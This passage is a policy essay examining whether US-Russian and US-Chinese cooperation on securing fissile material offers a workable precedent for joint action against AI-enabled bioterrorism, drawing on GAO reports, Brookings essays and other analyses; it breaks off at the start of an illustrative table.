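# Nuclear material security and AI-enabled bioterrorism: do the conditions for cooperation between rivals carry over?

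## The argument from nuclear security to AI-enabled bioterrorism

Nuclear material security means guarding, counting and removing the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear explosives, to keep these materials from thieves and terrorists. Countries that aimed nuclear missiles at each other have done some of this work together, most famously the United States and Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. AI-enabled bioterrorism, a newer worry, is a biological attack by a non-state actor (a person or group acting for no government) in which an AI system gave material help with planning, design or laboratory work.

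Several writers argue that because Washington and Moscow cooperated to keep the materials for a nuclear bomb from terrorists, Washington and Beijing should be able to cooperate against terrorists who use AI to build a biological weapon. Whether this argument holds depends on what made the nuclear cooperation possible, and on how many of those conditions still apply when the dangerous items are computer files, laboratory services and knowledge.

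### Fissile material, model weights, design tools and DNA

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and raising that share, a process called enrichment, is difficult and expensive. The Asan Institute's *Fissile Material* gives 20 percent as the usual threshold for "high enriched". Plutonium comes from used reactor fuel, after a reprocessing plant has separated it. A terrorist group could hardly run an enrichment plant in secret, so it would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had it. This is why guards and inventories at the sites that hold it can do so much to prevent nuclear terrorism.

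Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper that treats advanced AI as a national-security problem, adds that they can also modify the model and remove its safeguards. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access, so that they can refuse a request or close an account. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In either case, the worry is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with other available means, such as the internet.

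A biological design tool is a more specialised AI model, trained on biological data, that proposes or evaluates sequences (the order of the units in DNA or a protein) or structures. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a 2026 collection of essays from the Brookings Institution, writes that such tools can speed up the discovery of treatments and could also help a malicious group design something harmful. He does not measure how much they would help such a group. In the same collection, Qi Haotian adds that these tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, access to materials across borders, and the online spread of practical know-how.

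A biological design can't harm anyone until someone physically makes it. Companies do part of that work by making DNA or RNA to order from sequences that customers send. At this step, at least, the dangerous item is a physical product with a seller. The checks these companies make on what a customer has ordered and who the customer is are called DNA synthesis screening.

Either kind of attack could hurt both rivals. A nuclear explosive destroys one place, but governments share the danger because none of them can know in advance whose city it would be. A contagious disease crosses borders on its own, so the country the attacker chose may not be the one that suffers most. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this capacity to self-replicate as unique to biological weapons among weapons of mass destruction. Chan also describes a group that disguises an attack on one country so that another is blamed,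 and between two nuclear powers that mistake could be worse than the attack itself.

Some biological weapons do not spread from person to person, and these would harm their target much as a bomb does. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist, argues in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that contagion makes a weapon less attractive, because few people want one that may infect its user, and that AI does nothing to change this. He claims in support that nobody has used a biological weapon outside "a salad bar and a subway car", which overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The disincentive he describes is real for most groups but weak for one whose members expect to die.

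### Three nuclear aims that people run together

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *About IPFM* lists three purposes for controlling highly enriched uranium and plutonium: disarmament, halting the spread of nuclear weapons, and keeping them from terrorists. The policies for each purpose guard against different parties, and states can succeed at one while failing at another, though people often write as if they were a single policy because all three involve the same materials.

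| Aim | Guards against | Typical measure | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material security | Thieves and terrorists | Guards, inventories, removal of material from weak sites | Keeping AI help with biological attacks from non-state actors |
| Non-proliferation | States that do not yet have nuclear weapons | International inspection of civilian nuclear programmes | Export controls on advanced AI chips |
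| Arms control | Armed rivals | Agreed limits on missiles and warheads | Limits on military uses of AI |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, illegal transfer and similar malicious acts. It also carries out non-proliferation inspections. Meerburg (2009) describes how states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian programmes so that the agency can verify that they are not diverting material to weapons. In these inspections the government that owns the material is the suspect, whereas in material security it is responsible for guarding the material.

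The argument about bioterrorism concerns the aim in the table's top row, but its proponents often cite precedents for the other two aims. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the Nonproliferation Treaty with uniting the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, although the treaty mainly governs the conduct of states. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want the United States and China to work together against a rogue actor who uses AI to create a pathogen, and they cite arms control agreements, the non-proliferation regime and crisis hotlines as precedents. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) makes the comparison with US-Soviet work on nuclear safety, which usually means preventing accidents.

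Arms control, non-proliferation and material security need to be distinguished because the state of one is poor evidence about another. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the 2026 review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty ended without consensus. This would be very bad news for an argument from arms control or non-proliferation. It weighs less against an argument from material security, although the hostility that helped to end New START can also affect other joint work. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that American and Chinese experts proposed red lines around nuclear command systems and a hotline for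 military AI incidents. These proposals concern what each state might do to the other, so agreement on them would not show that the two can act together against terrorists.

### The premises and the conditions behind them

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to stating the argument outright. "Bitter adversaries", in their phrase, have found common ground on safeguarding dangerous materials, and they did so from self-preservation. The example is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to contain unsecured weapons material in Russia. If Washington now treated advanced AI chips as it treats fissile material, the paper continues, it might encourage Beijing to do the same. The item to lock up in their version is the chip, with bioterrorism as one of the harms that locking it up should prevent. Applied directly to bioterrorism, the argument runs:

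1. Rival states cooperated to keep fissile material from terrorists while they went on competing over nuclear weapons.
2. They could do so because certain conditions held.
3. AI-enabled bioterrorism is a similar danger, which the United States and China share.
4. Therefore the United States and China can cooperate against it.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because a shared danger gives both sides a reason to cooperate but not necessarily the means. For the argument to work, the two cases must have similar conditions for cooperation as well as a similar danger. Most writers who cite the precedent do not address this. Four conditions matter most.

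- There is a necessary input, something without which no attack is possible. Locking it up then stops every attacker, however skilled or well funded.
- The input has clear custodians. A custodian is the body that physically holds a dangerous item and can be made to answer for it, so a government that wants the item secured knows whom to approach.
- Progress is checkable. Each side can find out whether the other has done what it promised, for example by looking at a new fence or at the results of material accounting, the measured records of what a site holds, receives and sends out.
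- The competitive cost is low. A country's warheads deter its rival just as well after it puts better locks on its stores.

These conditions are a reconstruction of why nuclear cooperation worked, and there are other explanations. Lewis attributes it mainly to fear. Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War, the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them how close they could come to another war, and agreements followed. He sees no comparable shared perception about AI, notes that China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and calls proposals for an international agreement premature.

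Others think that the common interest already exists. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026) draws on his time as US national security adviser and names novel bioweapons among the threats that terrorists with AI could pose to both countries. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists half a dozen commentators who want the two governments to work together on AI risks. The list shows that experts and columnists see a shared danger, but it doesn't show that the leaders do. However, Lewis's evidence comes largely from agreements that limited what the superpowers themselves could do, and a pause in development is a much bigger request than better locks. Governments probably need less fear to agree to a small measure than to a large one.

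### Zheng Lefeng's three pillars

Zheng Lefeng, writing in the Brookings collection, addresses the comparison most directly. The collection's contributors take part in a Track II dialogue (talks between experts from two countries who do not speak for their governments) that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Zheng grants that the Nonproliferation Treaty was aimed primarily at states, but argues that decades of practice under it produced an indirect and effective system for keeping nuclear capability from non-state actors.

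He says three things supported that system. Strict controls made critical materials and technologies hard to acquire. Export controls, nuclear security conventions and national obligations made each government responsible for regulating the institutions, companies and individuals in its territory. The major powers also came to agree that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable, which left terrorists little room to operate.

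Zheng argues that none of this can be applied directly to AI. The technology has a low barrier to entry and both civilian and harmful uses, and companies sell it everywhere. Models, computing power and data are spread across the civilian economy, often beyond effective state oversight, so governments cannot rely on limiting quantities or controlling materials. Traditional counterterrorism is also much less effective, because it monitors physical goods, money and hierarchical organisations, and a few people with an AI system may leave little trace in any of them.

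Zheng's reasons count against controlling material, which depends on a necessary input, and against holding governments responsible for whoever has it, which depends on a clear custodian, but not against shared norms. Two governments can still agree that AI-enabled bioterrorism is intolerable when AI is cheap and widely available, and Zheng wants them to agree on such "red lines" and then take them to other countries. He also thinks this would do little harm to either country's competitive position, because the aim would be to restrict third parties and leave each country's own AI development alone. He therefore supports cooperation even without much of the nuclear approach, but he calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient, because malicious users would move to whichever systems had the weakest rules.

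Zheng's essay treats AI misuse as one thing, which limits its use here. Spreading disinformation takes little more than a computer, but a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and a place to work, so controls on physical goods may still catch an attacker. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings scholar who replies to Chan in the collection, is less hopeful about such controls. He points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier, and that states have never managed to devise a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. He still sees promise in screening people who seek access to advanced DNA synthesis tools.

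### Hatz on useful analogies

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, disagrees with the many critics who dismiss nuclear comparisons altogether because of differences like those Zheng lists. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched scholarly databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, and found 43. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

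The studies Hatz reviews report several differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software and hard to detect, it has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz's central claim is that the analogy can still be useful, because much of what researchers do with it does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivals might behave and where their situation differs from the nuclear one. It also supplies warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place nuclear technology under an international body, and one study in the review attributes this to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. The analogy also provides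 precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound extreme. Hatz counts it as a lesson, too, when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This seems right, but it does not make the argument about bioterrorism sound. Hatz herself says that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and inferring from the nuclear record that Washington and Beijing *can* cooperate is much closer to transferring a policy than to borrowing a vocabulary. She also left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so authors who think the comparison is a waste of time were less likely to be included.

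Few of the 43 works deal directly with material security. The closest may be Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, or withheld it from them. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that complex technologies were harder to share because helping with them takes close technical cooperation, which risks exposing each side's secrets. This finding is a reason for caution about checkable progress even in the nuclear case. The review also reports that Sastry and colleagues see a limit to the comparison between AI chips and uranium, because the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

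### Which differences matter

To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that a difference between uranium and AI removes a condition on which the nuclear cooperation depended. For example, the fact that AI is software would be an objection if it meant that nobody could tell who holds a dangerous model or whether a government has secured it.

Sullivan lists five ways in which AI differs from nuclear arms control, and they affect the four conditions differently. Verification is harder, he says, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot count algorithms in the same way, which bears on the condition of checkable progress. The same AI model can advance science and cause terrible harm, with no line as clear as the one between a power station and a bomb, which threatens the condition of low competitive cost. Many private companies build AI in the United States, so the custodians are more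 numerous and are not arms of the state. Sullivan also says that arms control dealt chiefly with states threatening states, whereas AI risk includes non-state threats. This is an objection to using arms control as the model and, if anything, favours using material security instead. Finally, disagreement about how far and how fast AI will develop removes none of the four conditions directly, but it makes lasting rules harder to write.

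A relevant difference between nuclear security and AI-enabled bioterrorism may not weaken the argument, because the nuclear cooperation may never have fully met the condition in question. For example, if American and Russian officials worked together for years without being able to check each other properly, then poor checking cannot by itself rule out cooperation on AI. It is also uncertain whether the conditions explain the nuclear cooperation, because rivals have rarely secured dangerous material together and history cannot be rerun with one condition removed.

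If the argument fails, the nuclear precedent gives no reason to expect cooperation against AI-enabled bioterrorism, but the two governments might still cooperate for other reasons, which is roughly Zheng's position. The argument may also hold for some items and not others. A company that makes DNA to order has an address, a customer list and a product it can decline to ship. A file of published model weights has none of these, so the argument could hold for the company even if it fails for the file.

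## How rival states secured nuclear material together

Most of the nuclear precedent comes from Russia. Between 1993 and 2014, American specialists helped Russian institutes guard and count their fissile material, and the United States paid for most of the improvements. American work with China was much smaller and dealt mainly with training and civilian sites.

### The stockpile after 1991

The Soviet Union produced up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report estimated that a bomb would take about 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium, though the Energy Department suspected that less might be enough. In 1999 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science,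 estimated that Russia held about 675 tonnes of such material outside weapons, much of it with only limited security.

Soviet officials had protected the material mainly by controlling people. They put the weapons complex in closed cities, kept its workers under surveillance and punished breaches severely. Two employees and a security officer had to be present whenever anyone handled the material. According to a Clinton-era document in the Clinton Library (2026), this protection had depended heavily on a closed society and the KGB, and Russia could no longer rely on either. Much of the material sat in ordinary laboratory buildings and sheds without adequate fences, alarms or detectors at the doors.

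The records were poor too. Soviet managers kept accounts to show that they had met production quotas, and some may have kept material off the books to cover future shortfalls. A Russian laboratory official told GAO that the Soviet Union had not carried out comprehensive physical inventories at its nuclear sites. When auditors visited a reactor institute at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, staff were working through 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel disks and could not yet give an exact number.

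Nobody knows how much fissile material thieves took in these years. An official at one weapons facility, where workers had gone months without pay, told GAO that gold and platinum had disappeared but no nuclear material had. The National Academies later found that each reported theft from a Russian site involved far less than a bomb needs, and that reports of attempted theft had been declining. They had no basis for estimating the number of unreported thefts, so the decline is weak evidence that the security work succeeded.

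### What the American teams did

Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, commonly called Nunn–Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, in 1991. It began as a Defense Department effort to help Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan secure the weapons they had inherited. Work on fissile material outside weapons started in 1993, and the Energy Department soon took it over under its own "material protection, control and accounting" programme.

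The first attempts went slowly. By the end of fiscal year 1995 the Defense Department had spent about $4 million of the $59 million it had set aside for this work in the four countries. Russia's atomic energy ministry had refused until January 1995 to let American experts into any facility with weapons-usable material, so in Russia they could work only on a production line for low-enriched fuel. American rules also required the programme to use American goods and services and to audit the results, which caused further delay.

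The Energy Department made faster progress by bypassing the ministries. In April 1994 it began the "lab-to-lab" programme, in which American national laboratories dealt directly with Russian institutes and could buy equipment from any supplier. The programme spent $14 million of its first $17 million within two fiscal years. It improved security at a Moscow research reactor that held about 80 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and placed detectors at three weapons facilities.

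GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes two phases of work at a typical site. During "rapid" upgrades, which took six to twelve months, workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, sealed containers and introduced a rule that two people must be present when anyone handled the material. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory. American officials considered theft by employees the greatest danger, and most of the measures against it came in the second phase. The Energy Department counted a building as "secured" even if it had only the rapid upgrades. By the end of fiscal year 2006 it had counted 175 of a planned 210 buildings as secured, but 51 of those 175 still lacked some of their planned upgrades.

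The teams also supplied armoured trucks and railcars, trained inspectors, helped to draft regulations and paid for a national database of nuclear material. American rules prevented them from giving guards weapons or paying their salaries, but allowed them to provide helmets, radios and winter uniforms. In 1999 a committee of the National Academies warned that technical systems would give much less protection if guards had no coats for outdoor patrols or had to leave their posts to look for food.

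Sites installed fences and alarms much faster than they measured the nuclear material behind them. The same committee found little progress on material accounting at almost all sites. Moscow's Kurchatov Institute had comprehensive paper records, but physical inventories in several buildings revealed numerous errors. The Energy Department did not use progress on accounting to judge its own success. The committee thought senior officials in both countries had paid too little attention to accounting. Without it, nobody can tell whether an employee has been removing small amounts of material over several years.

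Russian sites had an incentive to resist consolidation, which means moving material into fewer places so that there is less to guard. By 1999 a few institutes had gathered their material into fewer buildings, but no site had given its material up. Each wanted to keep the right to hold it, partly because holding it qualified the site for American money. In 2006 the Energy Department announced the removal of highly enriched uranium from a shipbuilding institute near St Petersburg, and the programme eventually converted more than 9.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to a low-enriched form, according to World Nuclear News' *Security of Russian nuclear facilities enhanced*. GAO still judged in 2010 that the consolidation effort had had limited success.

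Published totals for U.S. spending cover different things. GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001) gives $557.9 million for nuclear material security through fiscal year 2000. By the end of fiscal year 2006, the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material in Russia and elsewhere, and the Energy and Defense Departments together had spent about $920 million more on securing Russian warheads. The total of more than $1.8 billion in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) also includes spending on biological and chemical sites.

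### Buying uranium and removing it

Under a 1993 agreement, the United States also bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russian plants diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into fuel for American power stations, and the last shipment arrived in 2013. This was more trade than aid, since Russia was selling weapons material it no longer needed. The National Academies committee suggested that Russia spend part of the income on guarding its remaining weapons material.

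In third countries, the simplest way to protect nuclear material was to remove it. In November 1994 the United States flew 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in "Project Sapphire", a secret operation with the Kazakh government. Experts thought this was enough for 20 to 25 bombs. The uranium was apparently left over from a Soviet submarine programme, and Kazakh officials discovered it only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In 1998 a multinational operation moved nuclear fuel from an institute in Georgia to Scotland. With American help, Russia also took back Russian-origin fuel from Latvia, Uzbekistan, Serbia and other countries. The quantities ranged from 2.5 kilograms of fresh fuel in Latvia to 63 kilograms of used fuel in Uzbekistan.

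The United States and Russia most clearly worked together on a problem outside their own borders when they removed nuclear material from third countries. This work did not expose either country's weapons sites to the other. Project Sapphire is a weaker example of cooperation between rivals because the United States' partner was Kazakhstan.

### How the work in Russia ended

Congress had always intended Russia to take over the new security systems, with a deadline of January 2013 that was later extended to January 2018. In April 2007 NNSA, the Energy Department agency that ran the programme, announced a joint plan under which Russia would preserve the American-funded upgrades (NNSA 2007). But by 2010 GAO was questioning whether Russia's leaders were still committed to cooperating.

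The umbrella agreement for the work expired in June 2013, after Russia declined to renew it on the old terms. The two countries kept working together under a separate multilateral agreement until December 2014, when Russia ended nearly all nuclear security cooperation in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. Congress barred NNSA from funding new work in Russia from fiscal year 2015 unless the energy secretary granted a waiver, and no secretary had granted one by early 2020.

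GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reports that American teams had completed many of the planned upgrades at 25 Russian sites by the time cooperation ended. Between GAO's 2010 review and the final assessments of 2012 to 2014, the number of low ratings for a site's ability to maintain its systems fell by about half. But at one site, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were unfinished, and the Americans never learned whether the Russians completed them. At another, Russia withdrew before signing contracts for a new guard building and updated alarm software. Few Americans visited the sites after 2014, so nearly all direct American knowledge of their condition dates from that year or earlier.

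Some cooperation continued between NNSA and Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, with NNSA supporting the regulator on 11 regulations under a cost-sharing arrangement. Specialists told GAO that the rules had improved, but it was mostly unknown whether sites followed them.

### The smaller record with China

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began technical exchanges in 1994, including work on storing and monitoring fissile material. The exchanges stopped in 1999 after the Cox Report, by a committee of Congress, accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons secrets, which China denied. The dispute was about weapons design, but it also ended the work on securing fissile material.

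In 2004 the Energy Department started again with the civilian China Atomic Energy Authority. In Beijing in October 2005, the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. By the end of fiscal year 2006 the department had spent about $4.7 million on this work with China, compared with $45.3 million in Kazakhstan and $37.7 million in Ukraine. The department was still trying to open discussions with the Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory.

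Cooperation continued through the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of national leaders that President Obama began in Washington in 2010. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, though Russia stayed away from the last one. Governments mostly made pledges about their own material. In 2010 several promised to build training centres, and in January 2011 Obama and President Hu Jintao agreed that their countries would build China's together. The centre opened in 2016, according to Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. It trains people from across the Asia-Pacific region to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers.

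China and the United States also worked together on small research reactors that China had supplied to other countries, each with about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium in its core. With the IAEA, they helped convert Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018 to low-enriched fuel, and the original fuel went back to China. A thief would need the fuel from many such reactors to make a bomb. Even so, the conversions are among the best evidence that the two countries are willing to remove a danger from third countries, because neither gave up anything in its rivalry with the other.

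Thorpe thinks the two governments would now find it extremely difficult to build another such centre. The remaining cooperation is mostly a Track II dialogue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative and two Chinese organisations have run since 2018. At its July 2026 meeting at the Beijing centre, participants discussed AI in nuclear security, both as a way to improve accounting and as a source of cyberattacks and machine error. They agreed that people should remain involved in every decision about using AI at nuclear facilities, and that the IAEA needs money and authority to govern that use. Thorpe's organisation helps to run the dialogue, so he has a reason to think it useful, and the agreement committed neither government to anything. But the talks have continued for eight years while official relations deteriorated badly, and the Chinese co-organiser that runs the centre is a state body.

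### The four conditions against this record

Fissile material was necessary for making a nuclear weapon. Stern (1996) argues that protecting it became more important as knowledge of weapon design spread. The paper covers U.S. assistance programs for improving nuclear material protection, control and accounting in the former Soviet Union.

A necessary input gave the two governments a good place to concentrate their effort, but it didn't guarantee that they would stop every attacker. The 8 kilograms of plutonium in GAO's estimate are one part in 25,000 of what the Soviet Union produced, so a programme could secure nearly all of the stock and still leave enough for a bomb. Coverage was far from complete in 2000, when GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that the Energy Department had fitted security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them, and that most of the 113 held only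 small amounts.

It was clearer who was responsible for Russia's warheads than for its other nuclear material. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009), an article on the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, describes how the Defence Ministry had gathered its warheads into a fairly small number of sites under specialised troops. Warheads were relatively easy to track because they can be counted individually. The civilian nuclear agency's material was scattered across many facilities. In 1996 a US Energy Department official thought there might be as many as 35 facilities beyond the 80 to 100 on the American list.

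Still, each of these sites belonged to a state institution with a director, so when officials found material, as they did in Kazakhstan, they knew whom to ask about it. "Clear custodians" therefore describes the Russian case fairly well in the sense that somebody answerable to the government held each item, although the government had poor knowledge of what it held.

The Americans could inspect what they had paid for only at the sites they were allowed to enter. Russia refused them entry to one facility from 1999 to 2002, and when they returned they found equipment from 1998 in such disrepair that they had to spend about $800,000 repairing it. Rosatom, the successor to the atomic energy ministry, rejected a camera system meant to show Russian officials whether staff were following procedures, and 367 of the cameras went into storage. In 2006 it turned away GAO's auditors after they had arrived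 in Russia.

Despite these gaps, the work went on for two decades. Arms control would probably not have survived them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* credits strong verification with letting the superpowers trust each other to keep their arms agreements. A rival that secretly keeps extra missiles gains an advantage, but a Russian institute that let its fence rust gained nothing over the United States and put Russia itself at risk. Poor checking meant that the United States wasted some money, but it did not leave the country weaker than Russia, so it was easier to tolerate.

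Access was easier to get at research reactors, where cooperation carried little competitive risk, than at weapons plants, where the risk was high. The US Energy Department believed that two plants where Russia assembles and dismantles warheads held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials its equivalent plant, Pantex in Texas, hoping for a visit in return. Rosatom refused. Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing complex safety technology risks exposing secrets fits this pattern well, but it can't explain why Rosatom also rejected offers of help that would have required no access.

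National pride may have been part of the reason. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when the National Academies warned of weak security at Russian sites, a spokesman for the atomic energy ministry said claims that terrorists could steal plutonium were an attempt to deprive Russia of its status as a nuclear power. A government that admits its nuclear material is poorly secured gives its rival something to use against it, even when the security measures have no military value.

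The four conditions also fail to explain why cooperation with Russia broke down in 2014, because none of them changed much that year. A bomb still required fissile material, and the same Russian bodies held it, in buildings that Americans had been visiting for years. Cooperation broke down because the political relationship changed. The Cox Report had caused a similar breakdown in the exchanges with China in 1999. In Belarus, American sanctions kept the Energy Department out for years after it completed its first upgrades in 1997, and the team that returned in 2003 found faults that needed immediate repair. The conditions may make cooperation possible, but they didn't protect it from unrelated quarrels.

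### Did cooperation create its own conditions?

In 1993 Russia had no reliable inventory of its fissile material and was not admitting American experts to the sites that mattered. Critics of the comparison with AI often point out that nobody has a reliable inventory of dangerous models or biological designs, and that neither the United States nor China would admit the other's inspectors. If the nuclear cooperation produced the records and access that people now describe as its preconditions, their absence from AI today is much weaker evidence against the comparison than the critics suppose.

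The history supports much of this reply. The lab-to-lab programme started at research reactors before the ministry had opened its sites with weapons-usable material to the official programme. In January 1995 the ministry agreed to upgrades at five sites, and more followed within a year or so. By 1999 Americans had access to most of the places where they believed weapons-usable material was kept, and the National Academies committee considered mutual trust among officials and working scientists essential to this. Specialists from the Kurchatov Institute acted as intermediaries for the navy's fuel stores, so that work could begin at sites too sensitive for Americans to approach directly. In 2001 the two governments signed an access agreement, but it had little effect at many important sites. They later agreed on remote video monitoring at some sensitive buildings where American teams had not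 been able to work.

Cooperation was therefore partly responsible for access and, more slowly, for inventories, but not for the necessary input. It did not make uranium scarce or difficult to enrich, and the Soviet state had brought the material into guarded, government-owned buildings decades before any Americans arrived. The teams were improving control over physical objects that a government already held, which is much easier than starting by finding out who holds them.

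Trust also grew unevenly. The refusals at the two warhead plants came after a decade of successful work elsewhere, and in 1999 the National Academies committee had predicted that Americans would probably never get into the most sensitive buildings. Americans gained access through cooperation where Russia had been cautious or disorganised, but not where it had a strong military reason to keep foreigners out.

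The gains also needed upkeep. American teams knew a great deal about the 25 sites in 2014 but, by GAO's account, little about their condition five years later. If cooperation creates the conditions it depends on, it has to continue for those conditions to last.

I think the reply succeeds against anyone who says that verification must come first, but it doesn't show that cooperation can start anywhere. In Russia, the Americans had a Moscow research reactor, scientists willing to receive them, and a project that mattered to security but exposed few military secrets. A proposal for AI needs a comparable starting point, which general appeals to the nuclear precedent don't provide.

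### Weak Russia, American money

Several conditions unrelated to the nuclear material helped cooperation in Russia. In the 1990s the Russian state was short of money, its nuclear workers went unpaid and its institutes needed contracts. The National Academies committee heard that some institutes would agree to any approach the Americans favoured if funding came with it, and that some Russian teams worked hard before an American visit and then slackened until the next contract. It also met Russian specialists who took professional pride in their work and cared about keeping weapons material from spreading, and it thought that Russian institutes generally carried out their contracts very well. Money was not the only motive, but Russia seems very unlikely to have admitted so many Americans to its nuclear sites without it.

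Russia's weakness also motivated the United States. American officials worried that Russia was too weak to guard its own nuclear stores, and they could pay to improve security there. The help went almost entirely in one direction. Russian specialists visited American facilities, but the United States did not ask for Russian help in securing them. James Lewis's explanation that fear of war drove the nuclear agreements therefore fits the Cold War treaties better than this programme.

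A government that accepts a rival's money to secure its nuclear material is admitting a failure, and the admission becomes more embarrassing as the country recovers. Specialists told GAO in its 2020 review that Russia would expect equal treatment in any future programme and would not want to look like a recipient of American funds. Russia also wanted to link nuclear security to discussions of nuclear energy and science, which the United States had refused. The specialists expected any new work to be mainly training and information exchange, with few upgrades to Russian sites. Russia had also depended on American money, and some doubted that it had replaced the funds it lost.

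Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus also received American money in the 1990s, but they were not competing with the United States over nuclear weapons. GAO found them more willing than Russia to accept help in the early years. By the end of 2006 the Energy Department had completed every upgrade it then planned outside Russia, while 32 areas in Russia's weapons complex had received none. The other countries had far fewer buildings, so the comparison isn't a clean test. But it suggests that money worked best where there was little rivalry, which is a discouraging sign for efforts to apply the lesson to the United States and China.

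Unlike Russia in the 1990s, China can pay for its own guards and alarms, and no American official could plausibly offer to rescue its nuclear complex. The two countries therefore worked as equals, through demonstrations, training and technical exchange, which is the form GAO's specialists now expect any future work with Russia to take. This work produced a centre, a few reactor conversions and a dialogue that continues, but no public account suggests that it gave Americans anything like the access they had in Russia.

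This smaller record is a better guide to what the two countries might do about AI-enabled bioterrorism, though it is less impressive than the one people usually cite. Equal partners can exchange methods and act together in third countries, as they did with the research reactors, and neither has to accept the humiliation of being rescued. But neither Washington nor Beijing needs the other's money to guard its own laboratories, so the offer of aid that helped gain access in Russia would not work in China.

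## Whether controlling the input would prevent the attack

The American teams in Russia could improve security without knowing who wanted a bomb or how skilled they were, because every bomb required the same material. No single item is required for every AI-enabled biological attack, except possibly DNA made to order. Taking an AI model away from an attacker would still make some attacks less likely, by an amount that depends on how much the model helps and what the attacker could use instead.

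### Necessary and contributing inputs

Fissile material is a necessary input to a nuclear weapon. A contributing input only raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and an attacker can do without it or find a substitute.

AI can contribute to a biological attack but isn't necessary for one, as the 2001 anthrax letters show. An attacker who uses AI can also use textbooks, videos and colleagues, and if one model refuses, another may not. Models don't supply materials or equipment, and they can only describe the skills that people learn at the bench.

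Controlling a necessary input also helps only if governments can withhold it. A biological attack needs ordinary laboratory equipment, but schools and hospitals need it too. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, bases its case largely on this point. Countries that hold plutonium and enriched uranium can decide who else gets them, whereas AI has no equivalent input. Computer chips come closest, but smugglers move them, competitors learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

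The same commentary describes AI as one of several things that make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire. It lists a larger supply of people with physics doctorates as another, and adds that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". The point holds, because restricting one input leaves an attacker with the others. The comparison is a little glib, though, since a chatbot subscription is much quicker to get than a doctorate.

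A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why this matters. Suppose that an attack has five steps, that each has a 50 percent chance of success, and that success at one does not change the odds at the next. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 75 percent, the overall chance becomes 0.75² × 0.5³, or about 7 percent.

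| Situation | Chance of success |
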